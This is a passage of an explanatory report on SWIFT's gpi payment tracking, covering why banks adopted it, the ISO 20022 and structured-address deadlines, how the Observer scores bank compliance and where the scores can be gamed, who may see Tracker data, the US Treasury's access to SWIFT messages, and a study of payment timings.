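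### Demand or compulsion?

One explanation for gpi's reach is that large banks wanted it and the others followed their customers' business. The best evidence is gpi's growth before confirmations became compulsory, from about 10 per cent of SWIFT's cross-border payments in March 2018 to more than 60 per cent by January 2020, according to Aite Group. No rule required a bank to send anything through gpi.

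Banks also had a financial reason to join. SWIFT said banks had told it that gpi cut their costs for handling enquiries by as much as half. Aite Group cited a bank in the Middle East whose customer queries fell by 95 per cent after it added tracking to its customer website in 2018. Both figures come from SWIFT or a paper it paid for, and the second concerns one unnamed bank. But enquiries used to involve so much manual work that a bank with many outgoing payments could plausibly save a lot.

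Compulsion also played a part in the growth. The UETR mandate took effect in the middle of it, and by the summer of 2019 banks knew they would have to confirm payments as well. A bank that had already paid for software to handle both had less left to do to become a gpi member. SWIFT had also announced that it intended gpi to become the standard for all cross-border payments on its network by the end of 2020. Navinder Duggal of DBS, a Singapore bank that had joined early, predicted in March 2018 that extending the Tracker to all payments would push more banks to join. If he was right, some of the apparent demand came from the mandate.

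For the banks that had not joined, compulsion seems the better explanation. They could start sending confirmations in November 2019, a year before they had to. The number that did so would most directly show how many would have taken part voluntarily, but SWIFT's guidance from April and July 2020 did not include it.

An older case suggests that it would have been low. SWIFT had added an optional format to the MT 103 that let banks enter the payer's and recipient's names and addresses in a set structure, so that computers could screen them more easily against sanctions lists. Few banks used it, so in 2015 the payments working group decided to abolish the free-text alternative in November 2020. The structured version mainly helps the banks that screen the payment later, while the first bank has to collect and enter the data, so the work and the benefits fall on different banks, much as with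 confirmations.

It seems most likely that demand moved the bulk of the traffic to gpi and a SWIFT requirement brought in the remaining banks. Demand also made the requirement easier to impose, because by the time it applied to every bank, those with the most traffic already had systems that could meet it.

### The slower move to ISO 20022

SWIFT dropped its 2015 decision on addresses before it took effect, which suggests that mandates have limits. By 2020 the move to ISO 20022 was under way, and SWIFT thought it made more sense for banks to collect the data in the detail the new standard would need. It added that changing customer data took banks several years.

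SWIFT's users chose ISO 20022 for cross-border payments in 2018. From March 2023 until 22 November 2025, banks could use either the new messages or the MT ones. SWIFT reported in a press release that week, *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022*, that 97 per cent of payment instructions were in the new format. The network could have rejected the remaining 3 per cent, but a temporary service converted them automatically. By August 2026 the share in the new format had risen to more than 98 per cent. The change of format succeeded, but it took seven years from the decision, while the UETR took under two years from gpi's launch.

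The difference is partly that adding a UETR was a smaller job than adopting ISO 20022. A bank only had to handle one extra field of 36 characters, whereas ISO 20022 required it to replace whole messages and the software that read them.

Getting banks to structure addresses proved harder still. In 2023 SWIFT's users agreed that from November 2026 payment messages would have to give at least the town and country in separate fields, and that the network would reject addresses written only as free text. To ease the change, SWIFT allowed a mixed format from November 2025, with the town and country in their own fields and the rest as text. In *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (March 2026), SWIFT estimated that about 65 per cent of payment messages still contained unstructured addresses, but insisted that the deadline "must be adhered to".

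Five months later, SWIFT deferred all the payments changes in that year's release and set no new date for the addresses. PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps* dates the announcement to 27 August 2026. SWIFT said in its statement that large parts of the industry in all regions could not meet the requirement, and that several communities had formally asked for more time.

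Other bodies with similar deadlines changed them too. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the Bank of England postponed its own November release to stay aligned. The European Payments Council, which writes the rules for euro payments across much of Europe, dropped its deadline of 15 November, according to The Paypers' *EPC delays unstructured address end date for SEPA*.

In March SWIFT had explained that it couldn't offer a fallback because address information has to come from the bank's customers. Connecting software can make up a valid UETR because the value is arbitrary, but it can't make up the town where a supplier has its office. SWIFT offered free software that sorts existing address text into fields, but if the text doesn't include the town, the bank still has to ask the customer.

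The threat of rejection was also much less credible than in 2018. If the share had still been near 65 per cent in November, enforcing the rule would have stopped a large part of the world's cross-border payments, including payments to customers of banks that had prepared. When most banks are late, the deadline gets postponed, so the threat only forces a bank to fix its systems if few others are late.

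The delay also affected changes unrelated to addresses, because a Standards Release puts many changes on one date. SWIFT said it would phase in the other payments changes separately. It moved the securities and trade changes to the first quarter of 2027, since some markets needed them for faster securities settlement.

SWIFT had already relaxed another payments mandate before August. Banks were supposed to start sending all payment cancellation requests through gpi's Stop and Recall service in November 2026. SWIFT postponed this by a year after feedback from banks, according to its *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*. For addresses, it promised an update by December 2026.

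## How are banks held to the reporting rules?

Because the network cannot reject a report that a bank never sent, SWIFT relies on scores. It calculates how often each bank follows the rules and shows the bank its own result. If the bank keeps falling short, SWIFT shows the result to other banks too. SWIFT runs two such schemes. Members of gpi must follow a detailed rulebook, and almost every bank that receives customer payments must also meet the simpler standard of Universal Confirmations.

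### One agreement among all members

Each bank that joins gpi accepts one rulebook and owes the same service to every other member. SWIFT calls its rulebooks "multilateral service level agreements". A service level agreement is a contract that sets out how well one party must perform a service for another. If the 150 or so banks that had joined by March 2018 had signed such agreements in pairs, they would have needed about 11,000 (150 × 149 ÷ 2).

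This matters most for banks that have no direct dealings. The supplier, rather than bank A, chose bank C, but the rulebook still requires bank C to report promptly to bank A.

A bank that joins agrees to all the rules for customer payments, cover payments and answering requests to stop or recall a payment, according to SWIFT's criteria for certifying payment software (SWIFT, 2019). SWIFT keeps the rulebook in a restricted part of its website, so outsiders know the rules mainly from the guides SWIFT has published.

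### The four measures

Members see the scores in a dashboard called the Observer, or Observer Insights. The fullest public account of the method is SWIFT's *Observer Insights Frequently Asked Questions*, from 2018. SWIFT updated the dashboard in the middle of each month with the previous month's payments, and gave each bank a percentage on up to four measures. This is what a bank had to do for a payment to count in its favour:

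| Measure | Intermediary bank | Beneficiary bank |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Send the payment on, or report a delay, by the deadline | Confirm the credit, or report a delay, by the deadline |
| Traceability | The same, with no deadline | The same, with no deadline |
| Transparency of deductions | List its fee in the onward message, or deduct nothing if the sender pays all costs | List its fee in the confirmation, or deduct nothing if the sender pays all costs |
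| Unaltered remittance information | Pass the text on exactly as it arrived | Not scored |

The originating bank gets no score. Timing starts when it sends its first message, and Nilsson and colleagues could not observe the time before that, even with SWIFT's own data. Bank A could hold the firm's order for a day without lowering any bank's score.

The deadline depends on a cut-off time, which each bank publishes in the gpi Directory for each currency. Suppose bank C's cut-off for dollars is 15:00. If a payment arrives at 14:30 on Thursday, bank C has until the end of Thursday to report. If it arrives at 15:30 on Thursday, bank C has until the end of Friday, and if it arrives at 15:30 on Friday, until the end of Monday.

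The rulebook requires intermediaries to send a payment on "immediately", but SWIFT had no agreed way to measure that, so it scores them on whether they do so by the end of the day. Most are much faster. In the 2020 data that Nilsson and colleagues studied, intermediaries handled 78 per cent of payments in under five minutes.

The remittance measure, by contrast, was strict in 2018. An intermediary failed it if its system dropped a trailing space or turned a small letter into a capital. SWIFT planned to stop counting such changes as failures but had not set a date.

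### The quality index

SWIFT combines the percentages into one number, the gpi quality index. It first averages a bank's measures within each role, and then weights the two averages by the number of payments the bank handled in each role:

quality index = (I × a + B × b) ÷ (I + B)

Here I is the number of payments the bank handled as an intermediary, and a is the average of its four measures in that role. B is the number it received as beneficiary bank, and b is the average of its three measures in that role. SWIFT set the threshold at 90 per cent after consulting the members.

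SWIFT gives the example of a bank that handled 300 payments as intermediary and 500 as beneficiary bank. The 200 payments it sent as originating bank do not count.

| Role | Payments | Speed | Traceability | Deductions | Remittance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | 300 | 80% | 92% | 95% | 85% | 88% |
| Beneficiary bank | 500 | 90% | 92% | 95% | not scored | 92.3% |

The index is (300 × 88 + 500 × 92.3) ÷ 800, or 90.7 per cent, so the bank complies. As an intermediary, however, it missed the 90 per cent threshold on two of the four measures. It was late with 60 of the 300 payments and altered the remittance text of 45. The Observer marked each measure against the threshold, so the bank could see both failures, but the bank's overall status was green.

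The result also depends on how many payments a bank handles in each role. If the same bank had handled 500 payments as intermediary and 300 as beneficiary bank, with identical percentages, its index would have been 89.6 and it would have failed. A bank that acts only as an intermediary and is perfect on three measures can let the fourth fall to just above 60 per cent and still pass. Payments count equally whatever their value, so a late transfer of ten million dollars lowers the index as much as a late transfer of a hundred dollars.

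### Six months before other members know

When a gpi bank's index fell below 90, its own dashboard turned orange at once, but other members still saw the bank as green. The bank turned red for everyone only after six consecutive months below 90.

A bank that failed every month from January would have turned red in the mid-July update. Because the failing months had to be consecutive, a bank that failed from January to May, passed in June and failed again from July to November would apparently have stayed green to other banks all year.

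The Observer also let each bank see how its direct partners had handled the payments it sent them, without waiting for the six months to end. A large correspondent could therefore notice a weak partner early, but a bank further along the chain could not.

SWIFT does not publicly describe any automatic consequence for a bank that turns red, such as a fine or suspension. The pressure is meant to come from other banks. In *Delivering added-value*, a page on gpi's features, SWIFT says the scores help banks to have "fact-based discussions" with their correspondents and to choose new routes for payments. An intermediary therefore has good reason to care about its score, because if bank B scores badly, bank A can send its dollars through another bank. But bank A cannot avoid bank C, which holds the supplier's account, and bank C's report is the one the firm is waiting for.

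### The traffic lights for every bank

For Universal Confirmations, SWIFT measures only whether a bank reports on at least 80 per cent of the payments it receives in a week, within two business days. A bank that receives five payments a week can therefore miss one every week and remain compliant.

The colours are the same as for gpi, but the timetable is different. A bank that falls short for one week turns orange, then has 12 weeks to recover before it turns red. SWIFT gave banks their scores privately from May 2020, and gpi members had seen theirs since December 2019, according to SWIFT's *Observer rules*. The official count began on 5 September 2020, according to SWIFT's *Universal Confirmations measurement rules*, eleven weeks before reporting became compulsory. A bank that had done nothing to prepare could therefore turn red about two weeks after the rule took effect, although other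 banks could not see this until June 2021.

| | gpi members (2018 rules) | Universal Confirmations (2020 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| What SWIFT scores | Up to four measures, combined into one index | Share of payments reported |
| Threshold | 90% | 80% |
| Period | Month | Week |
| Time to report | End of the day, adjusted for the bank's cut-off | Two business days |
| When others see a failure | After six months in a row | After one week and a further 12 |
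| Consequence | Other members see the red status | Other banks see the red status, and the bank loses search features in the Basic Tracker |

Losing features is the only direct penalty in either scheme. A red bank cannot search for its outgoing payments in the Basic Tracker until it is green again. It keeps access to the rest of the screen, which makes sense because a small bank may have no other way to send the missing reports.

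Losing access to the Basic Tracker is a mild deterrent. It matters little to a bank that sends very few foreign payments, and not at all to one that has never used the tracker. A bank that sends many payments and has no paid tracking would find it a nuisance, because its staff would have to go back to asking other banks where a payment is.

### What a good score can hide

The speed measure is called "same day value", but SWIFT states that it records whether a bank reported a status by the deadline, not whether it credited the customer. A report that the payment is pending is enough. In the earlier example, bank B held the firm's payment for more than 25 hours but gets a full score because it reported the delay on the first afternoon.

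Software can collect these marks without anyone looking at the payment. Oracle's *SWIFT gpi*, a set of notes on its bank payment software, describes an automatic end-of-day job that sends a report for every gpi payment still in a queue.

There are good reasons to count pending reports. Bank B had to check the supplier's name, and a score that penalized the delay would have given it a reason to rush the check. Bank A also learned on Monday that the payment was late, which is much of what tracking is for. But traceability also accepts a pending status, so a bank that reports a delay on the first day and never follows up seems to satisfy both measures. The Observer froze such a payment in its last status after ten days. It showed how many payments had remained unconfirmed, but the index did not include that figure.

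Banks also influence their own deadlines. A bank that publishes a cut-off of 10:00 has until midnight on Tuesday to report on a payment that arrives at 10:30 on Monday. It can publish one or two extra days for a currency if it says it needs them, and SWIFT does not score it on a currency for which it has published no cut-off. A change in the Directory took effect in the Observer the same day. Banks have some reason not to abuse this, because other members use the Directory to plan routes and an early cut-off makes a bank look slow to anyone choosing an intermediary, though again this does not threaten a beneficiary bank.

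The deductions measure works well when the sender has agreed to pay all costs. SWIFT then compares the amount that went in with the amount that came out, after allowing for charges paid separately, and counts any difference as a failure. But if a bank converted the currency, SWIFT used the exchange rate that bank had reported, so the bank could still earn a margin on the rate and pass the measure.

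When the recipient bore some or all of the costs, SWIFT only counted the fee entries. An intermediary passed if the message it sent had one more entry than the message it received. A zero standing in for an unknown fee counted as an entry, so bank B would have scored the same if it had taken its 15 dollars and written 0. Intermediaries that changed the charge code, for example from "sender pays" to "shared", broke the rulebook, but in 2018 SWIFT left such changes out of the deductions measure "for now" and only counted how often they happened.

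Missing reports can also drop out of one part of the average, because SWIFT applied the deductions measure only to payments with a completed status. Suppose a beneficiary bank reports on time on 86 of 100 payments, lists its fee on each of the 86, and never reports on the other 14. It scores 86 per cent for both speed and traceability. If the 14 do not count towards deductions, it scores 100 per cent there, and its average is 90.7, the same as the index in SWIFT's example.

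The largest omission from the scores is everything outside FIN. The Observer did not score payments that arrived by another network, such as a domestic clearing system, even when the bank belonged to gpi and had received the UETR. Universal Confirmations has a similar gap. If bank B passes a payment to a domestic system and reports the transfer, SWIFT counts that towards bank B's 80 per cent, although the record may never show that the supplier was paid. SWIFT cannot easily score a message it does not carry. But SWIFT (2025) reported that an average cross-border payment spends 80 per cent of its time in transit after it leaves the SWIFT network, so the scores miss a part of the route where many delays occur.

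### Could a bank report a credit it has not made?

The Tracker has no access to the supplier's account, and none of SWIFT's published rules describes an audit that checks a sample of reports against the accounts. A bank that reported every payment as credited on arrival but credited customers three days later would score very well.

One version of this required no false statement. A confirmation includes the date on which the customer gets the money, but in 2018 the speed measure was based only on when the report arrived. Bank C could report on Monday that it had credited the supplier with effect from Thursday, and still pass. SWIFT said it would change this but did not say when.

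The existing checks apply mostly to software. In 2019, SWIFT required a payment application to be able to read the beneficiary's account ledger before certifying it for gpi, and SWIFT's experts tested the product. Oracle's *SWIFT gpi/Universal Confirmation Message Generation* describes software that sends the credited status once the accounting is complete. The standard is lower for Universal Confirmations. Suppliers declare their own products ready, and SWIFT warns that it does not test or audit them. Entries typed into the Basic Tracker are not connected to the ledger.

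Banks probably have little to gain from lying, though. Reporting a payment as pending earns the same speed score as reporting it as credited, so a bank running out of time on Monday evening can tell the truth. A false report would also be recorded with the bank's name and the time, and the supplier would know that the money was not there. Mistakes seem a bigger risk than fraud, and they would enter the record the same way.

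### How many banks comply?

SWIFT shows individual scores to banks, but its public pages give only the thresholds. The closest figures date from just before reporting became compulsory. A 2020 SWIFT release, carried by Finextra as *Swift publishes report on gpi role in reshaping cross-border payments*, put the share of gpi payments confirmed to the beneficiary at 56 per cent by value, based on second-quarter data. That is surprisingly low for a scheme whose members were supposed to report on 90 per cent. It does not prove that members were breaking the rules, because a payment can leave gpi partway or stay pending even when every member in the chain complies.

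Nilsson and colleagues' sample from September and October 2020 gives a similar picture. It contained only payments with a confirmed credit, which made up 48 per cent of all cross-border payments on SWIFT by number. The true share of confirmed payments was somewhat higher, because the sample left out payments within one banking group and euro payments inside the euro area. The 48 per cent is not a compliance rate either, because the unconfirmed payments include some to banks that did not yet have to report.

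There is only indirect evidence of how well banks have complied since the mandate. SWIFT now publishes a checklist for banks that have moved to ISO 20022. In it, SWIFT asks them to look for units flagged orange or red, check whether their migration plans left out confirmations for the new pacs.008 message, and make sure that staff know how to confirm one. This suggests that some banks stopped reporting when they switched to the new format. How many did so is unknown, but publishing the share of banks in red each month would settle the question.

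### The rules since 2020

The 80 per cent threshold and the 12-week period are still in force, and the duty to report now covers pacs.008 as well as the MT 103. The penalty has narrowed. In July 2020 SWIFT warned that red banks would lose search and tracking in the Basic Tracker, but the current rules mention only losing search for outgoing payments.

The threshold for gpi members is still 90 per cent, but SWIFT's current guidance refers to a confirmation rate for each role and does not mention the quality index. If SWIFT now judges each role separately, the bank in its 2018 example could no longer make up for poor work as an intermediary with better work as a beneficiary bank. Banks still publish their own cut-off times. Oracle's *Generic Wires ISO*, which covers a later version of the software, describes the program looking up these times in the gpi Directory for pacs.008 payments, as it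 did for the older messages.

SWIFT has also started a separate scheme with stricter promises for payments by consumers and small businesses. When it announced the scheme in September 2025 with a group of more than 30 banks, they still had to work out how to make sure that members kept the rules. SWIFT (2026) expected more than 25 banks to be using it by the end of June. SWIFT's *A new standard for cross-border consumer-originated payments* now puts the number at over 30, with more than 100 institutions committed. Members must state the cost in advance and deliver the full amount. This closes the gap around the zero fee, because any shortfall shows up in the sum that arrives. SWIFT calls these rules "enforceable", though its public description does not say what happens to a bank that breaks them. The scheme is voluntary and does not replace gpi, so a payment like the firm's 10,000 dollars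 may still travel under the older rules.

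## Who may see what in the Tracker?

The Tracker holds the payment records behind the Observer's scores of bank performance, and SWIFT opens those records to far fewer people than the scores. According to SWIFT's 2018 overview of the gpi services, a member can track only the payments it is a party to. An outsider can't track a payment just by knowing its UETR, whereas anyone with a courier's tracking number can usually follow the parcel.

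The table shows each viewer's access as SWIFT's public documents describe it. Some of those documents date from 2018 and 2020.

| Viewer | What the viewer can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| gpi bank in the chain | Status, route, amounts, fees and exchange rates | Only payments it takes part in |
| Bank with only the Basic Tracker | Basic status of payments | No route, fees or exchange rates |
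| Paying company | Status, and usually route and amounts, through its bank | The bank decides whether to pass on fees and exchange rates |
| Beneficiary | Status through its bank; with inbound tracking, also advance notice, remittance text, fees and route | Its bank has to offer the service |
| gpi member outside the chain | Other banks' compliance status | No payments |
| SWIFT | Messages on its network and reports to the Tracker | SWIFT's own policies and data protection law |
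| Central bank or regulator | Aggregated data on request | Individual payments only through a legally enforceable request |
| The public | Published statistics | No individual payments |

### A view of the whole chain

A gpi bank can see the whole payment, including steps it took no part in. Bank A can see bank B's instruction to bank C and bank C's credit to the supplier.

The same goes for fees, such as the 10 dollars that bank C took at the end of the example. A correspondent can therefore learn what other banks charge on payments it handles, but not on payments between its competitors.

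Banks outside gpi began to appear in the record when extended tracking started in November 2018, but they could not consult it until the Basic Tracker arrived in November 2019.

The legal basis for this wider view is hard to determine from public documents. SWIFT's *Personal Data Protection Policy* (2025) allows SWIFT to pass transaction data to an organisation that sent or received the message and is involved in the transaction. Read strictly, that would keep bank A from seeing anything about bank B's message to bank C. Bank A's access seems to rest on the gpi contract terms, which the policy refers to. The detailed terms are in SWIFT's customer documentation, and its public pages don't list which bank may see which field.

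### Customers' names

In 2018 the Tracker did not extract customers' names, so bank C could not tell whose payment was approaching. SWIFT was testing a change that would make the Tracker extract and store the customers' details as soon as bank A sent an MT 103 with a new UETR. Only the bank that holds the recipient's account, named in field 57 of the message, could then retrieve them. Bank B did not need this access because it would see the names in the message. In a longer chain, a second intermediary would still have to wait for its own message to see them.

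The restriction limits the names to banks that would normally see them, but bank C sees them earlier than it otherwise would, and sometimes sees them for payments that never arrive. If bank B had rejected the firm's payment over the sanctions match, bank C could still have learned that somebody had tried to pay the supplier.

### Checking text without keeping it

Remittance text can show what a firm buys and from whom. SWIFT compares hashes to check that intermediaries have not altered it.

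A hash function applies a fixed rule, so the same text always gives the same code. A toy rule for invoice numbers might multiply each digit by its position and add the results. Invoice 2047 then gives 2×1 + 0×2 + 4×3 + 7×4 = 42. If bank B swaps the last two digits, 2074 gives 2×1 + 0×2 + 7×3 + 4×4 = 39. Anyone comparing 42 with 39 can tell the number has changed without knowing what it was.

The toy rule would miss some changes, because 8344 also gives 42. Real hash functions produce much longer codes and mix the text so thoroughly that changing a single letter gives a completely different code, and two different texts are extremely unlikely to have the same code.

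A good hash can't be reversed, but anyone who has the hash and knows the function can test guesses at the original text. There are only 10,000 four-digit invoice numbers, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second, so the method protects a long description of goods better than a bare invoice number. Mixing a secret value into the calculation would prevent such guessing. In its 2018 answers on the Observer, SWIFT did not specify the function or mention a secret value.

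SWIFT's statement in those answers that it did not store remittance text can only apply to the tracking and scoring data. The text is part of the MT 103, and SWIFT states on its privacy page that some of its messaging services store message data for 124 days so that customers can retrieve messages after a disaster or in a dispute. FIN is one of these services, so SWIFT holds the full text in the message store for about four months, even if the Tracker has only the hash.

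### What companies receive

A company is not part of the payment chain and sees only what its bank shows it. In the 2018 pilot for companies, SWIFT divided the information into a mandatory set and an optional set, and the Tracker sent both to the company's bank, bank A. Bank A had to forward the mandatory set to the company unchanged, but it could remove the optional set, which covered the fees, exchange rates and charge codes of each bank in the chain.

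SWIFT did not explain why it left this choice to the banks. A likely reason is that fees and exchange rates are commercially sensitive. If the firm could see that bank B took 15 dollars, it might ask why bank A had not chosen a cheaper intermediary. If a bank converted the currency, the firm could compare the bank's rate with the market rate and work out its margin.

The choice hides less when the customer can see the amounts sent and received. SWIFT's current Frontend Tracker, which banks can build into their own apps and websites, shows both. According to SWIFT, each entry also has a status, the UETR, a time and the route. The firm can subtract 9,975 from 10,000 and see that the payment cost 25 dollars along the way, though not how much each bank took. With a currency conversion, the subtraction no longer reveals the fees, because they are mixed with the exchange margin.

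Recipients have gained the most since 2018. SWIFT announced "inbound tracking" after a pilot with 19 banks and companies such as Airbus, Alibaba and Nokia. It notifies recipients as soon as a customer starts a gpi payment and gives them the remittance information, fees and route. In the example, the supplier would hear of the payment and its invoice number on Monday morning, and learn that afternoon that the payment was on hold.

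This helps the supplier's bookkeeper match the payment to the invoice using the amount before fees. It also reveals information about the firm, such as when it really sent the money and whether a bank has stopped the payment for a possible investigation. SWIFT's announcement does not say whether the Tracker now keeps the remittance text for this service, so the 2018 statement that SWIFT only hashed it may no longer hold for the whole system.

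### What competitors can learn

Besides the scores, the Observer shows a member how much gpi traffic it sent to every other member in a month. It does not show how much other members sent, so a member cannot use it to learn how much business two competitors do with each other.

Within a bank, the basic subscription covers up to ten users, and the bank can restrict what each user sees. The Observer also keeps its information longer than the message store does. In 2018 it offered figures for the current and previous year. SWIFT's public policies give no retention period for the payment records in the Tracker.

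### What SWIFT does with the data

SWIFT can see more than any single bank because the messages cross its network and the reports go to its database. The legal limits depend on what it uses the data for. In European data protection law, a "controller" is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. SWIFT's personal data policy lists gpi tracking among the services it covers, and SWIFT and the banks are joint controllers for running those services.

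SWIFT is the sole data controller when it uses data for statistics and product development. Under the policy, this use covers names, addresses, account numbers and transaction references such as the UETR. SWIFT supplies banks with aggregated statistics as a business product. It may also analyse transaction data to develop new services if this serves its users jointly.

Another product uses statistics on individual accounts. SWIFT calls these "pseudonymised", meaning that a code replaces the account number. Somebody with the key can still link the code to the account, so the data aren't anonymous. SWIFT uses the statistics to help banks check payment details in advance and to detect unusual payments. It sells the detection as a fraud-control service, and announced an enhanced version for January 2025.

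SWIFT was selling analysis of its traffic before it combined gpi tracking data with these products. A-Team Insight's *Swift Adds Compliance Analytics Tool for Network Traffic Data* describes a tool that let banks study their own traffic and look for unexpected activity. The UETR and the confirmations make the traffic data more useful because SWIFT can now follow a payment to its outcome.

People can object to SWIFT's use of their account numbers in the pseudonymised statistics, and SWIFT handles those objections with their bank's help. It refers most other requests to the bank, which is also responsible for telling customers how SWIFT uses their data. Few customers could avoid SWIFT altogether. *Information on credit transfer payments using the SWIFT network*, from the Irish bank PTSB, says that Irish banks have no alternative to SWIFT for international payments and treats a payment order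 as implied consent to sending the necessary data abroad.

### The US Treasury and SWIFT's messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before gpi, the US Treasury obtained large amounts of data from SWIFT's American server to trace people who financed terrorism. It used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first asking a judge. The New York Times uncovered the programme in June 2006, as WatersTechnology's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose?* recounts.

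Privacy International's *An open letter to the CEO of SWIFT on other covert programmes* argued that the arrangement broke privacy law. The campaign group had complained to regulators in 38 countries. SWIFT officials had told the group that they had no choice, because SWIFT had an office in the United States and refusing would have broken American law. Bank Systems & Technology's *TowerGroup Report Questions Criticisms of SWIFT Data Subpoenas* reported that a research firm defended SWIFT and saw the affair as part of a larger problem of who controls data across borders.

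European data protection authorities sided with the critics at first. According to MineOS's *Data Privacy Hub*, a vendor's glossary, they found several breaches of data protection principles, particularly in the transfer of personal data outside Europe. SWIFT objected strongly to their opinion. In December 2008 the Belgian authority issued a decision, which SWIFT presented as confirmation that it respected the law. The decision also divided the legal duties between SWIFT and the banks, and SWIFT's current policy is based on that division.

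SWIFT also changed where it stores messages. Its board approved a new structure in October 2007, partly to ease the privacy concerns. Messages between customers in Europe now stay in centres in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and those between American customers stay in the United States and Switzerland. If a French bank instructs an American one, SWIFT stores the message on both sides of the Atlantic.

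Under this arrangement the Treasury could no longer get messages between European banks from the American centre, so the European Union and the United States negotiated another way for it to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. Under the revised agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, verifies each American request before SWIFT supplies data from its European centre. The Treasury may use data from either centre only against terrorism and its financing.

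SWIFT describes the programme as targeted, audited and constantly overseen, but SWIFT is legally bound to cooperate, so this is not an independent assessment. Belgian and Dutch regulators investigated the security of its networks for six months and reported in 2014 that they found no sign of unlawful access by third parties. That finding does not settle whether governments lawfully obtain too much data.

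### Do these requests reach the Tracker?

The data at issue in 2006 cannot have included Tracker records, because the Tracker opened in 2017. The position today is less clear. SWIFT's personal data policy covers gpi tracking and allows SWIFT to disclose transaction data in response to legally enforceable requests, so Tracker records have no general exemption. The conditions for disclosure are in the separate Data Retrieval Policy, which SWIFT describes as covering traffic data (the contents of a message's header or trailer) and message data (the contents of the message itself).

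The UETR in an MT 103 is in the header, so it counts as traffic data. A status that an employee types into the Basic Tracker doesn't fit either definition as neatly, because it was never part of a message between banks. On its privacy page, SWIFT refers broadly to "data located in" its American and European centres, but does not state whether the Treasury has asked for tracking records. SWIFT publishes where it stores messages but not where it keeps the Tracker's records, and knowing that location would help to decide which of the two routes applies.

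An investigator who has the messages may not need the Tracker to follow a payment. In 2006, someone who had both bank A's message to bank B and bank B's message to bank C would have had to match them by names, dates and amounts. Since November 2018 both messages have had the same UETR, so a computer can match them immediately. The Tracker would add the banks' reports, which can show when bank C confirmed the credit or that bank B sent the money on through a domestic system.

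### Willingness to share and the risks of a central record

The limits on access probably made it easier for banks to share. Bank A learns how bank C handled one payment, and bank C learns the same about other banks when it sends money. Neither has to show a competitor its customer list or total business. Banks already trusted SWIFT, which they own, with the messages themselves, and an outside auditor checks its data protection controls every year.

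Banks' behaviour is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The banks that carried most of SWIFT's traffic joined gpi voluntarily, and Finextra's *Swift to deliver end-to-end tracking of all payment messages crossing the network* quotes Lars Sjögren of Danske Bank, who called the extension of tracking a "game-changer". But banks also expected to save money on inquiries, and nobody has tested whether they would have refused a more open design. The best sign that confidentiality matters to them is that when SWIFT brought together ten institutions to test sharing fraud data, the experiment relied on anonymous data and strong privacy controls.

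The opposing argument is that a central record can be used for more than its original purpose. Without the Tracker, an authority that wanted the history of the firm's payment might have needed records from three banks in three countries, but now one request to SWIFT might be enough. SWIFT can also find new commercial uses for the data, and the policy on product development gives it wide discretion.

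The surveillance concern applies more strongly to the message store than to the Tracker. The Treasury obtained SWIFT data for years before gpi existed, and the messages contain names and addresses that the Tracker did not extract in 2018. The Tracker adds the outcome of payments, and becomes more sensitive as services such as inbound tracking give customers more detail. Banks can influence these changes through SWIFT's board and their national user groups. The people and companies named in the payments can do so only through data protection law and any pressure they can put on their own banks.

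## What did tracking change, and what did it leave unchanged?

Because every message about a payment has the same reference, SWIFT can time the payment as well as locate it. Nilsson and colleagues from the secretariat of the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, the Bank of England, the National Bank of Belgium and SWIFT published a study of these timings in February 2022. They found that most payments moved quickly by the autumn of 2020 and that slow ones mostly waited at the last bank. It is harder to establish how much of that speed came from gpi.

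### Twenty million payments

The study's sample of about 20 million confirmed payments covered 141 countries and territories. These made up 48 per cent of SWIFT's cross-border payments by number but 56 per cent by value, so the average payment in the sample was nearly 40 per cent larger than the average payment outside it.

The median time was 1 hour 38 minutes, but the mean was 8 hours 36 minutes because a few very slow payments pull up the mean and hardly affect the median. Five hypothetical payments taking 3 minutes, 20 minutes, 1 hour 38 minutes, 6 hours and 35 hours would have the same median and mean as the real data. Four of the five arrive sooner than the mean, and without the slowest one the mean would fall to about two hours.

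Neither figure would help the firm much in predicting when its supplier will have the money, because that depends on where the supplier is. The median time was under five minutes on the fastest routes and more than two days on several of the slowest. It was less than 15 minutes for payments to North America and parts of Europe, and more than 22 hours for payments to Northern Africa and to Southern and Central Asia. The data cover over 57,000 possible routes, but the 20 busiest carried 15 per cent of the payments, and many of those 20 routes connect rich countries.

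The times also leave out nights, weekends and holidays at the beneficiary bank. If bank C is open from nine to five, receives a payment at 16:00 on Friday and credits it at 10:00 on Monday, the study counts two hours, although the supplier has waited 66. The study uses this measure to isolate the work that banks do on a payment, and reports that its conclusions held when every hour was counted.

### Where the time goes

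The study splits each journey into two legs. The in-flight leg starts when bank A sends its first message and ends when the last intermediary sends the instruction to bank C. The beneficiary leg runs from then until bank C credits the supplier.

Intermediaries passed on 78 per cent of payments in under five minutes, but beneficiary banks credited only 33 per cent that quickly. Just 25 per cent of payments were completed end to end within five minutes. On average, a payment spent almost eight hours at the beneficiary bank, roughly nine-tenths of the average total time. In the slowest regions, that share was above 95 per cent.

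Extra intermediaries added some time, but each added less on average than the beneficiary bank did. Most intermediaries are large global correspondents that have automated the work and operate almost around the clock. They also seem to be why the size of the time difference between the first and last bank had no measurable effect on speed. Direction mattered a little, with payments sent from east to west nearly 30 minutes faster on average than those sent the other way, probably because they were less likely to arrive at night.

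Larger payments were no slower than small ones. Currency conversion by an intermediary also made little difference to speed, although the data did not include conversions by beneficiary banks.

### Why some countries are slower

To find out what slows beneficiary banks down, Nilsson and colleagues compared the times with 75 characteristics of the receiving countries. The table shows four of them. The second column gives the share of the variation in beneficiary time that each explains by itself, and the third gives the least that it adds when paired with any of the others.

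| Characteristic of the receiving country | Explains alone | Adds at least | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 22.3% | 3.0% | Shorter times |
| Strength of capital controls | 20.3% | 1.4% | Longer times |
| Number of banks | 15.0% | 2.1% | Shorter times |
| Hours per day that banks are offline | 7.7% | 1.4% | Longer times |

Capital controls, which are government limits on money entering or leaving a country, can require a bank to collect documents from the recipient and report the payment to the authorities before releasing the money. The long waits in South Africa came from such controls. Long offline hours delay payments that arrive in the evening, and banks with long offline hours also tend to process payments in batches at fixed times. Income does not affect delays directly, but it goes together with competition, good infrastructure and lighter controls, and the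 study treats it as a stand-in for them.

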